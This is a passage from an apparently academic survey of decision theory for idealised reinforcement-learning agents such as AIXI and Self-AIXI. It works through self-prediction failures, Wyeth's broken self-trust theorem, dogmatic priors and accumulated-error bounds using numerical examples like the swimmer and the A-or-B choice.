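The agent is 99.9% certain that it will take the optimal action, A, and it is right about the reward for A. To value A, it supposes that it takes A, which leaves only the first hypothesis and an expected reward of 0.8. To value B, it supposes that it takes B. This rules out the first hypothesis, which had almost all the probability, and leaves an expected reward of 1. The agent therefore takes B and receives a reward of 0.

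Lowering the probability of the B hypothesis, even to one in a billion, does not prevent the loss. It is still the only hypothesis in which the agent takes B, so its weight still rises to 1 when the agent considers B. This holds for any probability above zero, and at zero the expected reward of B is undefined.

To compare this with separate beliefs, the example has to specify what each hypothesis implies about the action that the agent does not take. Let A pay 0.8 under both hypotheses, and let B pay 0 under the first and 1 under the second. An agent with separate beliefs keeps a probability of 0.999 on the environment in which B pays nothing, whichever action it considers:

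| Belief | Expected reward of A | Expected reward of B | Choice | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate | 0.8 | 0.001 | A | 0.8 |
| joint | 0.8 | 1 | B | 0 |

Given these details, the agent with the joint belief earns the worst possible reward even though it is certain that its policy is optimal. It is certain because, under each hypothesis, it takes the best action in the world that the hypothesis describes.

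This example violates the premise that the agent's beliefs about the environment and about its own choices are separate, and with it the premise that its belief about the environment is correct. Policy improvement still works by the agent's own estimates, since it expected to earn 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.8002 and found an action that it valued at 1. But that action is an improvement in an environment where B is certain to pay 1, and the agent began with a probability of only 0.001 that B pays anything. An error with a weight of 0.001 can distort an action-value by at most 0.001 when the beliefs are separate, but in a joint belief it can determine the whole prediction for an action that the agent thinks it is very unlikely to take.

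Meulemans and colleagues use the mutual information between policy and environment to measure how far a belief is from being separate. This is the average amount that learning one would reveal about the other. They prove that if the prior is separate, their planners behave exactly like planners with two sets of weights. In the A-or-B example, the mutual information is only about 0.011 bits. Because mutual information is an average, it gives little weight to rare actions, so it can be close to zero even when the action that matters reveals a lot about the environment.

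The agent would choose correctly if its main hypothesis allowed for the occasional slip. Suppose that hypothesis says "I take A, but with probability κ I take B by mistake and get 0". The expected reward of B is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999κ).

If κ is 0.01, this is about 0.09 and the agent takes A. If κ is 0.0001, it is about 0.91 and the agent takes B. The agent switches at about one slip in 4,000. Whether the agent is protected depends on the size of κ relative to the probability of the mistaken hypothesis, not on the agent's overall confidence. Meulemans and colleagues require every action to have positive probability so that the predictions are well defined, but this is not enough to protect the agent, since B has positive probability in the original example too.

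If the agent faced the same choice every day, it could learn from its mistake, as long as it also gave some weight to "I take B and get 0". One reward of 0 would eliminate the hypothesis that B pays 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a joint belief comes to predict correctly if it gives positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent's actual policy. The belief in the example gives that universe no weight, and an agent that chooses only once has no chance to learn from the result.

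Wyeth argues that the choice between separate and joint beliefs makes little difference if both cover a rich enough set of hypotheses. He shows that the probabilities they give to any history then differ by at most a constant factor, and he regards this difference as an inductive bias, a starting assumption that evidence can correct. This is reassuring about histories that the agent goes on to experience, but less so about an action it has never tried. In the example, the joint belief gives "B, and a reward of 1" a probability of 0.001, while separate beliefs with the same weights give it 0.001 × 0.001. These probabilities differ by a constant factor of a thousand, which is enough to make the agent choose B.

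Wyeth and Hutter found a related weakness in a much richer joint belief, which covers everything that a program could generate. They tested it in about the simplest environment possible, where each percept copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the joint belief never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole record of correct copies falls to zero. Their result relies on an opponent choosing those actions, and they do not know whether an agent with this belief would ever choose them itself. They also show that rescaling the belief's predictions to add up to 1, a standard adjustment, restores learning in every deterministic environment of this kind.

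The agent in the A-or-B example is also wrong about itself, since it takes the action it had given a probability of 0.001. Wyeth's self-trust condition rules out this belief because it requires the agent to be nearly certain of what it will actually do.

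## Correct self-prediction combined with a poor policy

An agent that satisfies claim (d) can still do badly. It may reject a good action because it expects to act badly afterwards. It then never takes that action, so its prediction of its own behaviour stays correct. Wyeth's self-trust theorem of July 2025, which he later marked as broken, would have ruled this out.

### The self-trust theorem

The agent in the theorem makes one-step choices with a joint belief; call it ρ. As before, μ is the actual environment and πₛ is the policy that the agent actually follows. Together they produce a distribution over histories, written μ^πₛ. The self-trust condition is

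ρ(h) ≥ (1 − δ) · μ^πₛ(h) for every history h.

Under this condition, the agent gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the truth about itself and its environment, and the remaining δ can go to anything. By the theorem, if μ is deterministic, then for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that an agent that satisfies the condition is ε-optimal in μ. The agent also stays ε-optimal at all later times if it discounts geometrically and never sees a tie for the best action.

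The agent only has to know that it makes one-step choices and will continue making them. Wyeth sums this up as "If you are locally optimizing and expect to continue, you are nearly globally optimal." He also wanted the agent's trust in itself to depend on prior weight rather than be built in, so that a robot in a radioactive room could still learn that its circuits sometimes fail.

The theorem was inspired by the case of complete certainty, in which an agent knows μ and knows what πₛ would do after every history. If πₛ always takes the best action given what it will do later, it satisfies the Bellman equations, which require the value at each history to equal the value of the best action there. A policy that satisfies them everywhere is optimal. It seems natural that an agent that is almost certain should be almost optimal. Wyeth foresaw that a tiny change in belief can reverse the choice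 between two actions of similar value and so change πₛ abruptly. He therefore tried to prove the theorem in two steps.

1. Show that the agent's estimate of each action is close to the best value achievable after that action. One lemma says that the estimate is not far too low, and another that it is not far too high. The action with the highest estimate is then nearly as good as the best action, provided that optimal play follows.
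2. Add up the small losses from all the agent's choices. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, rewards after the first 29 steps have a total weight of 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, so they can account for at most half of ε. The other half has to cover about 30 choices, so each action must be within about 0.0017 of the best.

The proof also has to show that self-trust persists as the agent learns. In a deterministic environment, the true hypothesis predicts every percept with certainty, so no percept can lower its probability. But the agent's own actions can lower it if the agent breaks ties at random. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 999 to 1 on the truth and tosses a fair coin at each of ten ties. If a rival hypothesis happens to predict all ten results with certainty, it gains a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and becomes slightly more probable than the truth. This is why the claim about later times excludes ties.

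### Where the proof fails

The broken part is the lemma that says the estimates are not far too low. Let Q(a) be the agent's estimate of action a, let Q*(a) be the value of taking a and then acting optimally in μ, and let T be the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry a weight below ε. The lemma states that

Q(a) ≥ Q*(a) − ε − Tδ.

Wyeth's proof first replaces the agent's estimate with the real value of taking a and then following πₛ, which introduces an error of δ. It then rewrites that real value as the value of taking the best action at every later step. But πₛ takes the action with the highest estimated value, which may not have the highest real value. The lemma assumes self-trust only after histories that πₛ can reach, while the best action is chosen from all actions, including those πₛ never takes. Wyeth identifies this gap in a later note, where he says that the agent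 can underestimate actions off its policy and that he does not think the theorem is true as stated.

For an action that the agent never takes, the replacement at the start of the proof fails as well. When the agent supposes that it takes a, the weight of the true hypothesis changes from 1 − δ to

(1 − δ) · πₛ(a) / ρ(a),

where ρ(a) is the total probability that the agent gives to taking a. If πₛ never takes a, this is zero. The whole estimate then comes from the δ of probability that the condition leaves free.

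### Sink or swim

The swimmer shows how large the loss can be. To keep the numbers simple, let staying at home pay 0.5 in total, jumping and swimming 1, and jumping and sinking 0. The swimmer is right about all of these payoffs. Its belief about itself is:

- With probability 0.999, "I stay".
- With probability 0.001, "I jump and then sink".

The swimmer evaluates jumping by supposing that it jumps. This rules out the first hypothesis and leaves the second, so the swimmer assigns jumping a value of 0. Staying is worth 0.5, so the swimmer stays, as it was 99.9% certain it would. The self-trust condition holds with δ = 0.001, but the swimmer receives 0.5 when it could have received 1.

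The swimmer stays at home to avoid sinking, but it would swim if someone threw it in. Once in the water, it would compare swimming, worth 1, with sinking, worth 0, and choose to swim.

As in the A-or-B example, making the rival hypothesis less likely does not reduce the loss. The loss is 0.5 for every δ above zero, so for ε = 0.4 no δ has the property claimed in the theorem.

Adding a little probability for every other course of action, as a belief that covers all programs would, does not help either. Suppose a thousandth of the 0.001 goes to "I jump and then swim". The swimmer then values jumping at 0.001 and still stays. It would jump only if it thought that, after jumping, it was more likely to swim than sink. That depends on how the 0.001 is divided, which the self-trust condition does not restrict.

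Separate beliefs protected the agent in the A-or-B example, but they make no difference here because the error concerns the agent's own later action. Suppose the swimmer is certain about the sea and gives a weight of 0.999 to the complete rule "stay, but swim if in the water". It follows exactly this rule, so claim (d) holds in the strictest sense. But jumping contradicts the rule, so when the swimmer considers jumping, it discards the whole rule, including the correct prediction that it would swim if in the water.

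The policy-improvement guarantee still holds, but it is weak because the swimmer gives no weight to the only optimal policy, "jump, then swim". If the swimmer acted out its self-prediction, it would earn 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995 on average, and it actually earns 0.5.

### Why overestimates come to light and underestimates do not

Self-trust limits the error in the agent's estimate for the action it actually takes. Suppose its policy is deterministic and it takes action c. The true hypothesis assigned c probability 1, so it keeps a weight of at least 1 − δ when the agent conditions on taking c. The agent's estimate for c is therefore within δ of what it will earn. With δ = 0.001, an agent that values its chosen action at 0.8 will earn between 0.799 and 0.801.

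An agent that satisfies the condition therefore cannot choose an action because of a large overestimate. If it valued a worthless action at 1 and every other action at less than 1, it would take the worthless action. That action would then be on-path, where self-trust requires the agent's estimates to be accurate. The agent in the A-or-B example chose a worthless action, which was possible only because it had given its own choice a probability of 0.001.

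The agent may still overestimate an action that it rejects. If A gives a reward of 0.8 and the agent believes B would give 0.7 when it would give 0, the agent takes A and the error does no harm. Underestimating an action is more dangerous because it gives the agent a reason to avoid that action. The action then stays off-path, where self-trust does not constrain the estimate and no experience corrects it. Claim (d) therefore guarantees that the agent gets about as much reward as it expected, but not that this is close to the most it could have got.

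### The five-and-ten problem

In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. This is the limit of the swimmer's problem as the probability of the rejected action falls to zero.

Suppose that the agent gives a probability of 1 − 1/n to "I take the five and get $5" and 1/n to "I take the ten and get x dollars". For every n, it values the ten at x. As n grows, it approaches certainty that it will take the five, whatever x is. At the limit, the value of the ten is zero divided by zero, so the belief doesn't determine it. The agent takes the ten if x is 10, which makes its prediction wrong, and takes the five as predicted if x is below 5. An agent that correctly expects to take the five must therefore have undervalued the ten.

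Meulemans and colleagues require the agent's belief to give every action positive probability, which is easy to achieve by including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random. When a belief gives some actions zero probability, they treat it as the limit of a sequence of beliefs that do not, and use that sequence to supply the missing predictions about what would follow those actions. But different sequences can have the same limit and supply different predictions, as different values of x do here. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any environment, there is a belief and a choice of missing predictions under which the agent following the policy considers it optimal, and everything the agent observes agrees with the belief.

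Wyeth considers an agent that reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its future decisions. The agent never divides by zero because it gives every finite history a nonzero probability. Wyeth leaves open what happens as learning drives the probability of an action very close to zero. The swimmer's case suggests that the outcome depends on which hypotheses still include the action by then.

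Demski and Garrabrant also discuss a version in which the agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take the ten, I get nothing". In classical logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so this one is true if the agent takes the five. An agent that found a proof of it would take the five, and by doing so would make it true. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, to show that the agent can find such a proof. Like the swimmer, the agent avoids the better option because it expects a bad result, so it never tests that expectation.

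### What a sufficient condition would require

The theorem becomes true if the agent trusts itself after every history and every action, including actions it never takes. The proof is short, though it is not in Wyeth's post. Suppose that whatever has happened and whatever action the agent considers, it gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to what would really follow if it took that action and then acted as it actually does. Every estimate is then within δ of the real value of taking that action and following πₛ afterwards. The action with the highest estimate can be at most 2δ worse than the best single action, since the agent may overrate its choice by δ and underrate the alternative by δ. This limits the one-step gap to 2δ after every history, so the overall shortfall is at most

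2δ / (1 − γ).

With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.02. The environment does not even have to be deterministic.

Under this stronger condition, when the swimmer supposes that it has jumped, it must still be at least 99.9% sure that it would swim. Being confident that it will stay at home does not meet the condition. Wyeth finds it clumsy to create self-trust by adjusting prior weights and would prefer to give the agent knowledge as logical statements. A statement such as "whenever I am in the water, I take the best action" would still apply after an unexpected jump, whereas a hypothesis that predicts staying would not. He does not develop this idea into an agent. The proposed remedies try in different ways to give the agent sound expectations about actions it would otherwise reject.

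### Assuming sensible behaviour off the path

The convergence theorem for Self-AIXI relies on the assumption that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy". Let the shortfall after a history be the best achievable value minus the value of carrying on as the agent predicts it will. Catt and colleagues require that from some time onwards,

average of the largest shortfall after any action ≤ (1 + α) · average shortfall after the agent's own action,

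where 1 + α must be less than 1/γ. The averages are over the histories that the agent expects under its own policy. If γ = 0.9, the worst action may leave a shortfall at most about 11% larger than the agent's own action does.

Wyeth objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion. The condition allows exceptions early on, so we can test this objection by letting the swimmer choose again every day. A day at home gives a reward of 0.5, the day of the jump gives 0, every day after a successful swim gives 1, and drowning gives 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, jumping and swimming is worth 0.9. The swimmer is almost certain that it will always stay home, and it spreads the small probability of jumping over all future days. Let s be the probability of swimming, given a jump.

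If the swimmer stays today, then tomorrow it could get 0.9 but expects about 0.5, a shortfall of 0.4. If it jumps, it could get 1 from the next day onwards but expects s, a shortfall of 1 − s. The condition therefore requires 1 − s to be less than 0.4/0.9, so s must be above 0.556. But the swimmer expects 0.9s from jumping and about 0.5 from staying, so it jumps when s is above 0.556. No swimmer that stays at home meets the condition, because one confident enough in its swimming to meet it would jump.

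Wyeth's objection is therefore correct for this example. The assumption does not explain why the agent would trust itself in the water. A theorem based on such a condition could still be useful if someone showed that the condition holds for an interesting class of agents. Catt and colleagues conjecture that it holds for Self-AIXI apart from some exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that nobody has shown this for any combination of policies and environments.

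In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues applied the same inequality to joint beliefs under the name "sensibly off-policy". They prove that, under this condition and some others, their agents become nearly optimal as judged by their own beliefs, even if they plan only a few steps ahead. They describe finding beliefs that satisfy the condition as an open problem, and show that a Solomonoff mixture, a very broad belief that gives more weight to short programs as AIXI's prior does, fails it. This result concerns joint beliefs, so it does not settle the conjecture about Self-AIXI, but it shows that a very broad belief does not guarantee the condition.

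### Planning the whole sequence

A planner would evaluate the plan "jump, then swim", find that it is worth 1, and jump. A k-step planner chooses its next k actions by search and predicts only the later ones. Meulemans and colleagues show that if k grows without limit over time and the agent's calculations become ever more accurate, the agent becomes nearly optimal by its own beliefs, even if it is not sensibly off-policy.

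An agent that plans a larger fixed number of steps, k, could still fail on a longer crossing. A two-step planner can plan the jump and one stroke. If the crossing takes k strokes, a k-step planner can plan the jump and every stroke except the last, which it has to predict. If it expects to give up at that point, it stays at home.

Meulemans and colleagues also explain why even a one-step planner might become far-sighted. As the agent's self-model learns to predict its one-step choices, each new choice builds on a prediction that already includes some planning, so the effective horizon grows to two steps, then three, and so on. This process cannot start for the swimmer, because the self-model learns from what the agent does. The swimmer never enters the water, so its self-model never observes the good choice it would make there.

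One drawback of planning is the computation it requires. With two actions and two possible percepts per step, an agent planning k steps ahead must consider 4ᵏ histories, about a million for k = 10 and a trillion for k = 20. Theorists who assume unlimited computing power can ignore this, but Self-AIXI was meant to avoid this search.

A planner also assumes that it will carry out its plan. Suppose that cold water really does make the swimmer panic and sink nine times out of ten. A planner that counts on swimming still expects to earn 1, so it jumps and earns 0.1 on average. An agent that correctly predicts its panic expects only 0.1 from jumping, so it stays at home and earns 0.5. Wyeth concludes that some trade-off seems unavoidable, since a swimmer that underrates itself does better by planning, one that panics does better by predicting its own actions, and neither can tell which it is before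 jumping.

### A fixed chance of every action

If the agent sometimes acts at random, every action has a nonzero probability under its true policy. Suppose that the swimmer does what it intends with probability 0.99 and the opposite with probability 0.01, and that it knows this. It assigns probability 0.999 to "I intend to stay, and if I end up in the water I intend to swim", and 0.001 to "I jump and then sink".

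The main hypothesis now allows for accidental jumps, so the joint probability of this hypothesis and a jump is 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999. Given a jump, the probability of the hypothesis is therefore 0.00999 / 0.01099, or about 0.91. Under this hypothesis, the swimmer would swim with probability 0.99 after jumping, so jumping looks worth about 0.90. This is more than 0.5, so the swimmer decides to jump. A swimmer with this error rate therefore cannot be both 99.9% certain that it intends to stay and correct about that intention.

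Like the slips in the A-or-B example, accidents have to be common enough compared with δ, and here their probability has to be slightly higher than 0.001. The requirement becomes much stricter if a good plan needs several unusual actions in a row. Three accidents in a row have a probability of one in a million, so δ must be well below that for the true hypothesis to dominate after all three.

The random actions that give the agent accurate expectations can also make the good option worse. A swimmer that intends to jump and swim now earns 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.985 on average, a loss of only 0.015, compared with the 0.5 it would give up by staying at home. But if the crossing takes 50 strokes and each stroke carries a 1% chance of sinking, the swimmer survives only about 60% of the time. With 100 strokes, it survives about 37% of the time, and staying at home, which earns 0.5, becomes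 the better choice.

Wyeth gives a convergence result for agents whose actions sometimes go wrong. If every action always has at least some fixed positive chance of occurring, and the agent's belief covers its environment, its policy and the way its actions go wrong, its estimates converge to the true action-values and it eventually picks nearly optimal actions. He admits in a footnote that he is "smuggling in a free exploration rate". The result concerns the long run, so it guarantees nothing for an agent that gets one chance to jump.

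The random actions must also be the agent's own, because an exploration rate is of little use to an agent that cannot collect its own data. Kim and Lee study AIQI, their agent with built-in exploration, when it has to learn from a history that another policy produced. They prove that for any exploration rate, and suitable settings of the agent's other parameters, there are environments in which some policy learns to be optimal from such a history but AIQI does not become even near-optimal. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI does learn to be optimal in these cases.

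### Choosing a cooperative oracle

Wyeth suggests that cooperative oracles might repair the theorem. His agent relies on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. The answers must be consistent with what those programs then do, and more than one set of answers may do so. A cooperative oracle would be one chosen to give good outcomes. Wyeth first mentions the idea for games between copies of an agent, and says he has not studied it.

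The swimmer shows why the idea might work. Suppose that it gives 0.999 to "I do whatever my decision procedure picks", and 0.001 to "I jump and then sink". What the first hypothesis predicts depends on the procedure, and the procedure's choice depends on that prediction. Two outcomes are consistent:

- If the procedure picks staying, only the second hypothesis includes a jump. Jumping looks worth 0, so the procedure picks staying.
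- If the procedure picks jumping and then swimming, a jump leaves a probability of 0.999 of swimming. Jumping looks worth 0.999, so the procedure picks jumping.

The swimmer today and the swimmer in the water are like two players who both do well if they coordinate. A cooperative oracle would select the second outcome, which would eliminate the loss of 0.5.

This does not work if the swimmer assigns the 0.999 to the fixed rule "I stay". Jumping then looks worth 0 whatever the oracle answers, and staying is the only consistent outcome. The self-trust condition does not distinguish between these beliefs because it depends only on the probabilities of histories, and in both cases the swimmer is 99.9% certain of the history in which it stays. A repaired theorem would therefore need both a special oracle and a stronger premise, namely that the agent trusts the procedure by which it chooses and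 not just a correct forecast of what it will do.

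## Optimal by the agent's own beliefs, poor in the actual world

The swimmer that stayed at home was right about the sea but wrongly expected to sink. An agent can do just as badly if it is right about itself but wrong about its environment. AIXI always follows a policy that is optimal in its mixture, ξ. It could be certain of this and still receive very little reward in the actual environment, μ.

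### Three sources of loss

Let π be the agent's policy and π* a policy that is optimal in μ. Suppose that π is ε-optimal by the agent's own lights, so V(π, ξ) is within ε of the best value that any policy has in ξ. We can split the agent's loss into three differences:

V(π*, μ) − V(π, μ) = [V(π*, ξ) − V(π, ξ)] + [V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ)] + [V(π*, μ) − V(π*, ξ)].

The first bracket is at most ε, because π* cannot be worth more in ξ than the best policy in ξ. Therefore

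loss ≤ ε + (how much the agent overrates its own policy) + (how much it underrates π*).

The earlier swimmer stayed at home because it thought a calm sea and a deadly one equally likely, but the sea was calm. Staying was optimal in its mixture and was worth 0.6 either way, so the first two terms were 0. The swimmer valued jumping at 0.45 instead of 0.9, so the last term, and therefore the limit, was 0.45. The loss was only 0.3 because the swimmer thought jumping was 0.15 worse than staying, which made the first bracket negative. If it had valued jumping at just under 0.6, the loss would still have been 0.3, and the limit would have been only slightly higher.

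Experience corrects one of these errors but can leave the other unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the error in a policy's value as a discounted sum of one-step prediction errors along the policy's path in the true world. Only the situations that the policy reaches contribute to the sum, and the agent sees exactly those situations, so it can learn its policy's value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that AIXI does learn this but generally does not learn the value of actions it never takes. If π* leads somewhere the agent never goes, the first two terms can be zero while the last one keeps its original size forever.

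### How to build a dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter used this gap to make AIXI follow almost any policy they chose. AIXI's prior is universal, meaning that it gives every environment in its class some weight. It favours environments with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the programming language or, formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because when predicting a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the upper limit on the number of mistakes only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such result holds for AIXI's actions.

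Their construction starts from a universal mixture ξ, a computable policy π that AIXI is to follow, and a small threshold θ. Leike gives a tidier version in his thesis:

1. Give every environment a twin. The twin behaves exactly like the original for as long as the agent follows π. From the first deviation onwards, it pays a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell".
2. Give the original environments a share θ of the total weight and their twins the remaining 1 − θ.

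The new prior is still universal, because every environment keeps at least θ times its old weight. As long as the agent follows π, the originals and the twins predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule never changes their shares. Continuing with π after history h is worth V(π, ξ | h), the same as before. Deviating is worth at most

θ · 1 + (1 − θ) · 0 = θ.

Whenever V(π, ξ | h) is above θ, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one according to the agent's beliefs. AIXI can abandon π only when it expects almost no reward from following it. Leike and Hutter call a prior that has this effect a dogmatic prior.

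For example, an agent is in a room where it receives a reward of 0.1 per step. It believes the room's door leads to "hell" with probability 0.95 and to "heaven", where the reward is 1 per step forever, with probability 0.05. The door actually leads to heaven.

| | Value in the agent's belief | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| stay in the room | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| open the door | 0.05 | 1 |

The agent stays in the room and earns 0.9 less than it would by opening the door. A million steps later, it still assigns hell a probability of 0.95, because both hypotheses predict the same rewards in the room. Its policy is optimal under its beliefs, and it correctly predicts what that policy earns, but it underestimates the value of opening the door by 0.95. If the room had paid only 0.04, the agent would have opened the door and found heaven.

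Despite the threshold θ, AIXI can do almost as badly as any computable policy. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, some universal prior makes AIXI earn within ε of what π earns in every environment. The dogma has to hold only until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible, which takes 44 steps with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. There are finitely many histories of that length, so θ can be set below the value of π after every one of them.

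A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even on simple tasks. Suppose the agent predicts bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3, and AIXI with a dogmatic prior matched to that policy does too, although tossing a coin would average 1/2. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling any arm that sometimes gives a reward.

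Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Every program on the modified machine begins with a string of m bits, which flips some of the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. All strings have the same weight, so every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the environment, whatever the agent does. The agent's choices therefore don't affect the rewards it expects, and every policy is optimal by the agent's own beliefs, including the one that performs worst in μ.

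Replacing probabilities with proofs does not avoid the problem. AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI, runs a policy only if it finds a proof that the policy never overstates its own value. In his thesis, Leike constructs a universal machine for which standard arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove this about any policy, so AIXItl has no policy to run.

### Best on average, but by whose weights?

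One might hope that AIXI is still the best agent in some broader sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states the sense precisely: AIXI does not earn the most in every environment, but no agent has a higher expected reward under its prior. Legg and Hutter built a measure of intelligence on this idea. A policy's score is its value in each environment, averaged with the weights of a universal prior:

score of π = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ).

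The agent that maximises value in ξ has the highest score by construction. Leike and Hutter show how much this depends on using the same prior for the agent and the test:

- AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses another universal prior.
- For ordinary AIXI, one can choose a test on which it scores almost 0 while other policies score almost 1.
- For any computable policy, even "do nothing", one can choose a test on which it scores almost as high as possible.

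The second result has a short proof. It uses a world where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. The proof gives that world a weight of 0.999 and spreads the remaining 0.001 over all environments in the usual way. Under these weights, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

An observer who knows that an agent is optimal under its own prior therefore cannot conclude that the agent does well under the observer's prior. The observer also needs a reason to think that the two priors agree about the environments that matter.

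A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition does not depend on the choice of weights. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments.

To see why, suppose some rival policy does better than π in one environment. The two policies must choose differently after some history that both can reach. Construct another environment that produces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent does what π would do next and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not Pareto-dominate π. By this argument, "jump, then sink" is Pareto optimal, because in some computable world there is treasure on the seabed and death at the surface. The argument needs only environments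 with finitely many states, so Pareto optimality remains trivial even if very complicated worlds are excluded.

### How far the remedies reach

Forcing the agent to explore can solve the problem. If someone makes the agent in the room open the door, it finds heaven, and the probability it assigns to hell drops to zero. But the same override would ruin an agent whose door led to hell. Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, approaches optimal behaviour on average over time if the agent's horizon grows slowly enough. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions it already considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

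A fixed training period can also fail to correct the agent's beliefs. Suppose an operator makes the agent pull a lever for 1,000 steps, and each pull gives a reward of 1. This evidence fits "the lever always gives 1" and "the lever gives 1 until step 1,000 and leads to hell afterwards" equally well. If the prior odds were 95 to 5 in favour of the second hypothesis, they are still 95 to 5 when training ends. The agent then stops pulling if leaving the lever alone is worth more than 0.05. A longer training period doesn't solve the problem, because another dogmatic prior could favour a hypothesis in which hell begins after that period.

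Exploration is safer when a more competent policy does it. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands exploration over to mentors, other policies that can take control. Over T steps, the expected number of exploratory steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) · log T, so their share shrinks towards zero. But one of the paper's main guarantees still depends on how much prior weight the agent gives the true environment.

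Optimism addresses the last term of the decomposition directly. If the best value the agent expects in ξ is at least the best value available in μ, then its loss is at most ε plus the amount by which it overrates its own policy, an error that experience can correct. Leike and Hutter mention optimism as a remedy alongside exploration, but it has the same drawback, because an optimistic agent opens the door whether it leads to heaven or hell.

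The other main reply is that a sensible programming language would not give absurd worlds so much weight. A lever that turns deadly at step 1,001 takes longer to describe than one that always pays, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give it less weight. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they find no satisfactory rule for excluding them. One candidate rule requires that the machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. For a dogmatic prior with θ = 0.01, translating standard programs takes at most 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the translator must include a description of π and θ, but this is short when π is a simple policy like "do nothing". The rule therefore does not exclude simple dogmatic priors, and it still requires someone to choose the standard machine. In 2010, Müller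 tried to derive natural machines from how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

An ordinary language may well contain no harmful dogma, but this isn't guaranteed. The earlier bound, which limits the loss to 2η for an agent that gives μ a weight of 1 − η, doesn't help here. A world whose shortest description has 100 bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so η is almost 1.

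One can also restrict the class of environments to those where the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no hell is permanent. Leike reports Hutter's result that a Bayesian agent limited to such environments, with finitely many states, becomes optimal if its horizon keeps growing. With a fixed discount factor, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent from exploring. For γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight, so the threat of 44 bad steps deters the agent almost as well as the threat of hell.

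### Small errors at every step

Dogmatic priors are very wrong about what happens off the agent's path, but an agent can also perform very poorly when its belief is slightly wrong everywhere. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers an agent that plans perfectly with a belief whose error is at most e, meaning that after every history and action, the probability it gives to any set of possible next percepts is off by at most e.

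They do not rescale values. Each step pays between 0 and 1, so the most that an agent can earn in total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The derivation has three steps:

1. The believed future and the actual future can be matched so that they still agree after t steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵗ. The expected reward at that point is therefore off by at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ.
2. Adding up the discounted errors limits the error in any one policy's value to 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)).
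3. The agent may overrate its own policy by this much and underrate the optimal one by as much, so the limit on its loss is twice as large:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

If γ = 0.99 and the agent's beliefs are never off by more than one percentage point (e = 0.01), the limit on lost value is 200 − 100.5 = 99.5 out of a possible 100. Beliefs this accurate therefore guarantee almost nothing about how well the agent performs.

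The limit is pessimistic, but not by much. In an example from Tětek and colleagues, the agent receives 1 per step until something goes wrong, and 0 forever after that. One action is perfectly safe, and the other carries a 2% risk at each step. The agent believes that both carry a 1% risk. It sees no difference between them, so it may take the risky action every time. The risky policy is worth 33.6 and the safe one 100, but the agent values both at 50.3. It overrates its own policy by 16.7 and underrates the safe one by 49.7, which together account for the whole loss of 66.4. (The printed proof gives the best possible value as 2/(1 − γ), but it should be 1/(1 − γ).)

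Patience makes the problem worse. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and e still at 0.01, the results are:

| Discount factor | Limit on the loss | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.165 | 0.153 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.664 |
| 0.999 | none (the formula exceeds 1) | 0.952 |

How much the agent can lose depends on what the 1% refers to. An agent that gives the actual environment a weight of 0.99 loses at most 0.02. An agent whose prediction may be off by 0.01 at each step can lose 0.664 with γ = 0.99, because the errors accumulate. By the formula, the error must be no more than about 0.0005 per step to limit the loss to 0.1 with this discount factor. Errors about rewards do not compound in this way. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent that misjudges every reward by up to 0.01 but predicts everything else correctly loses at most 0.02 on the rescaled measure.

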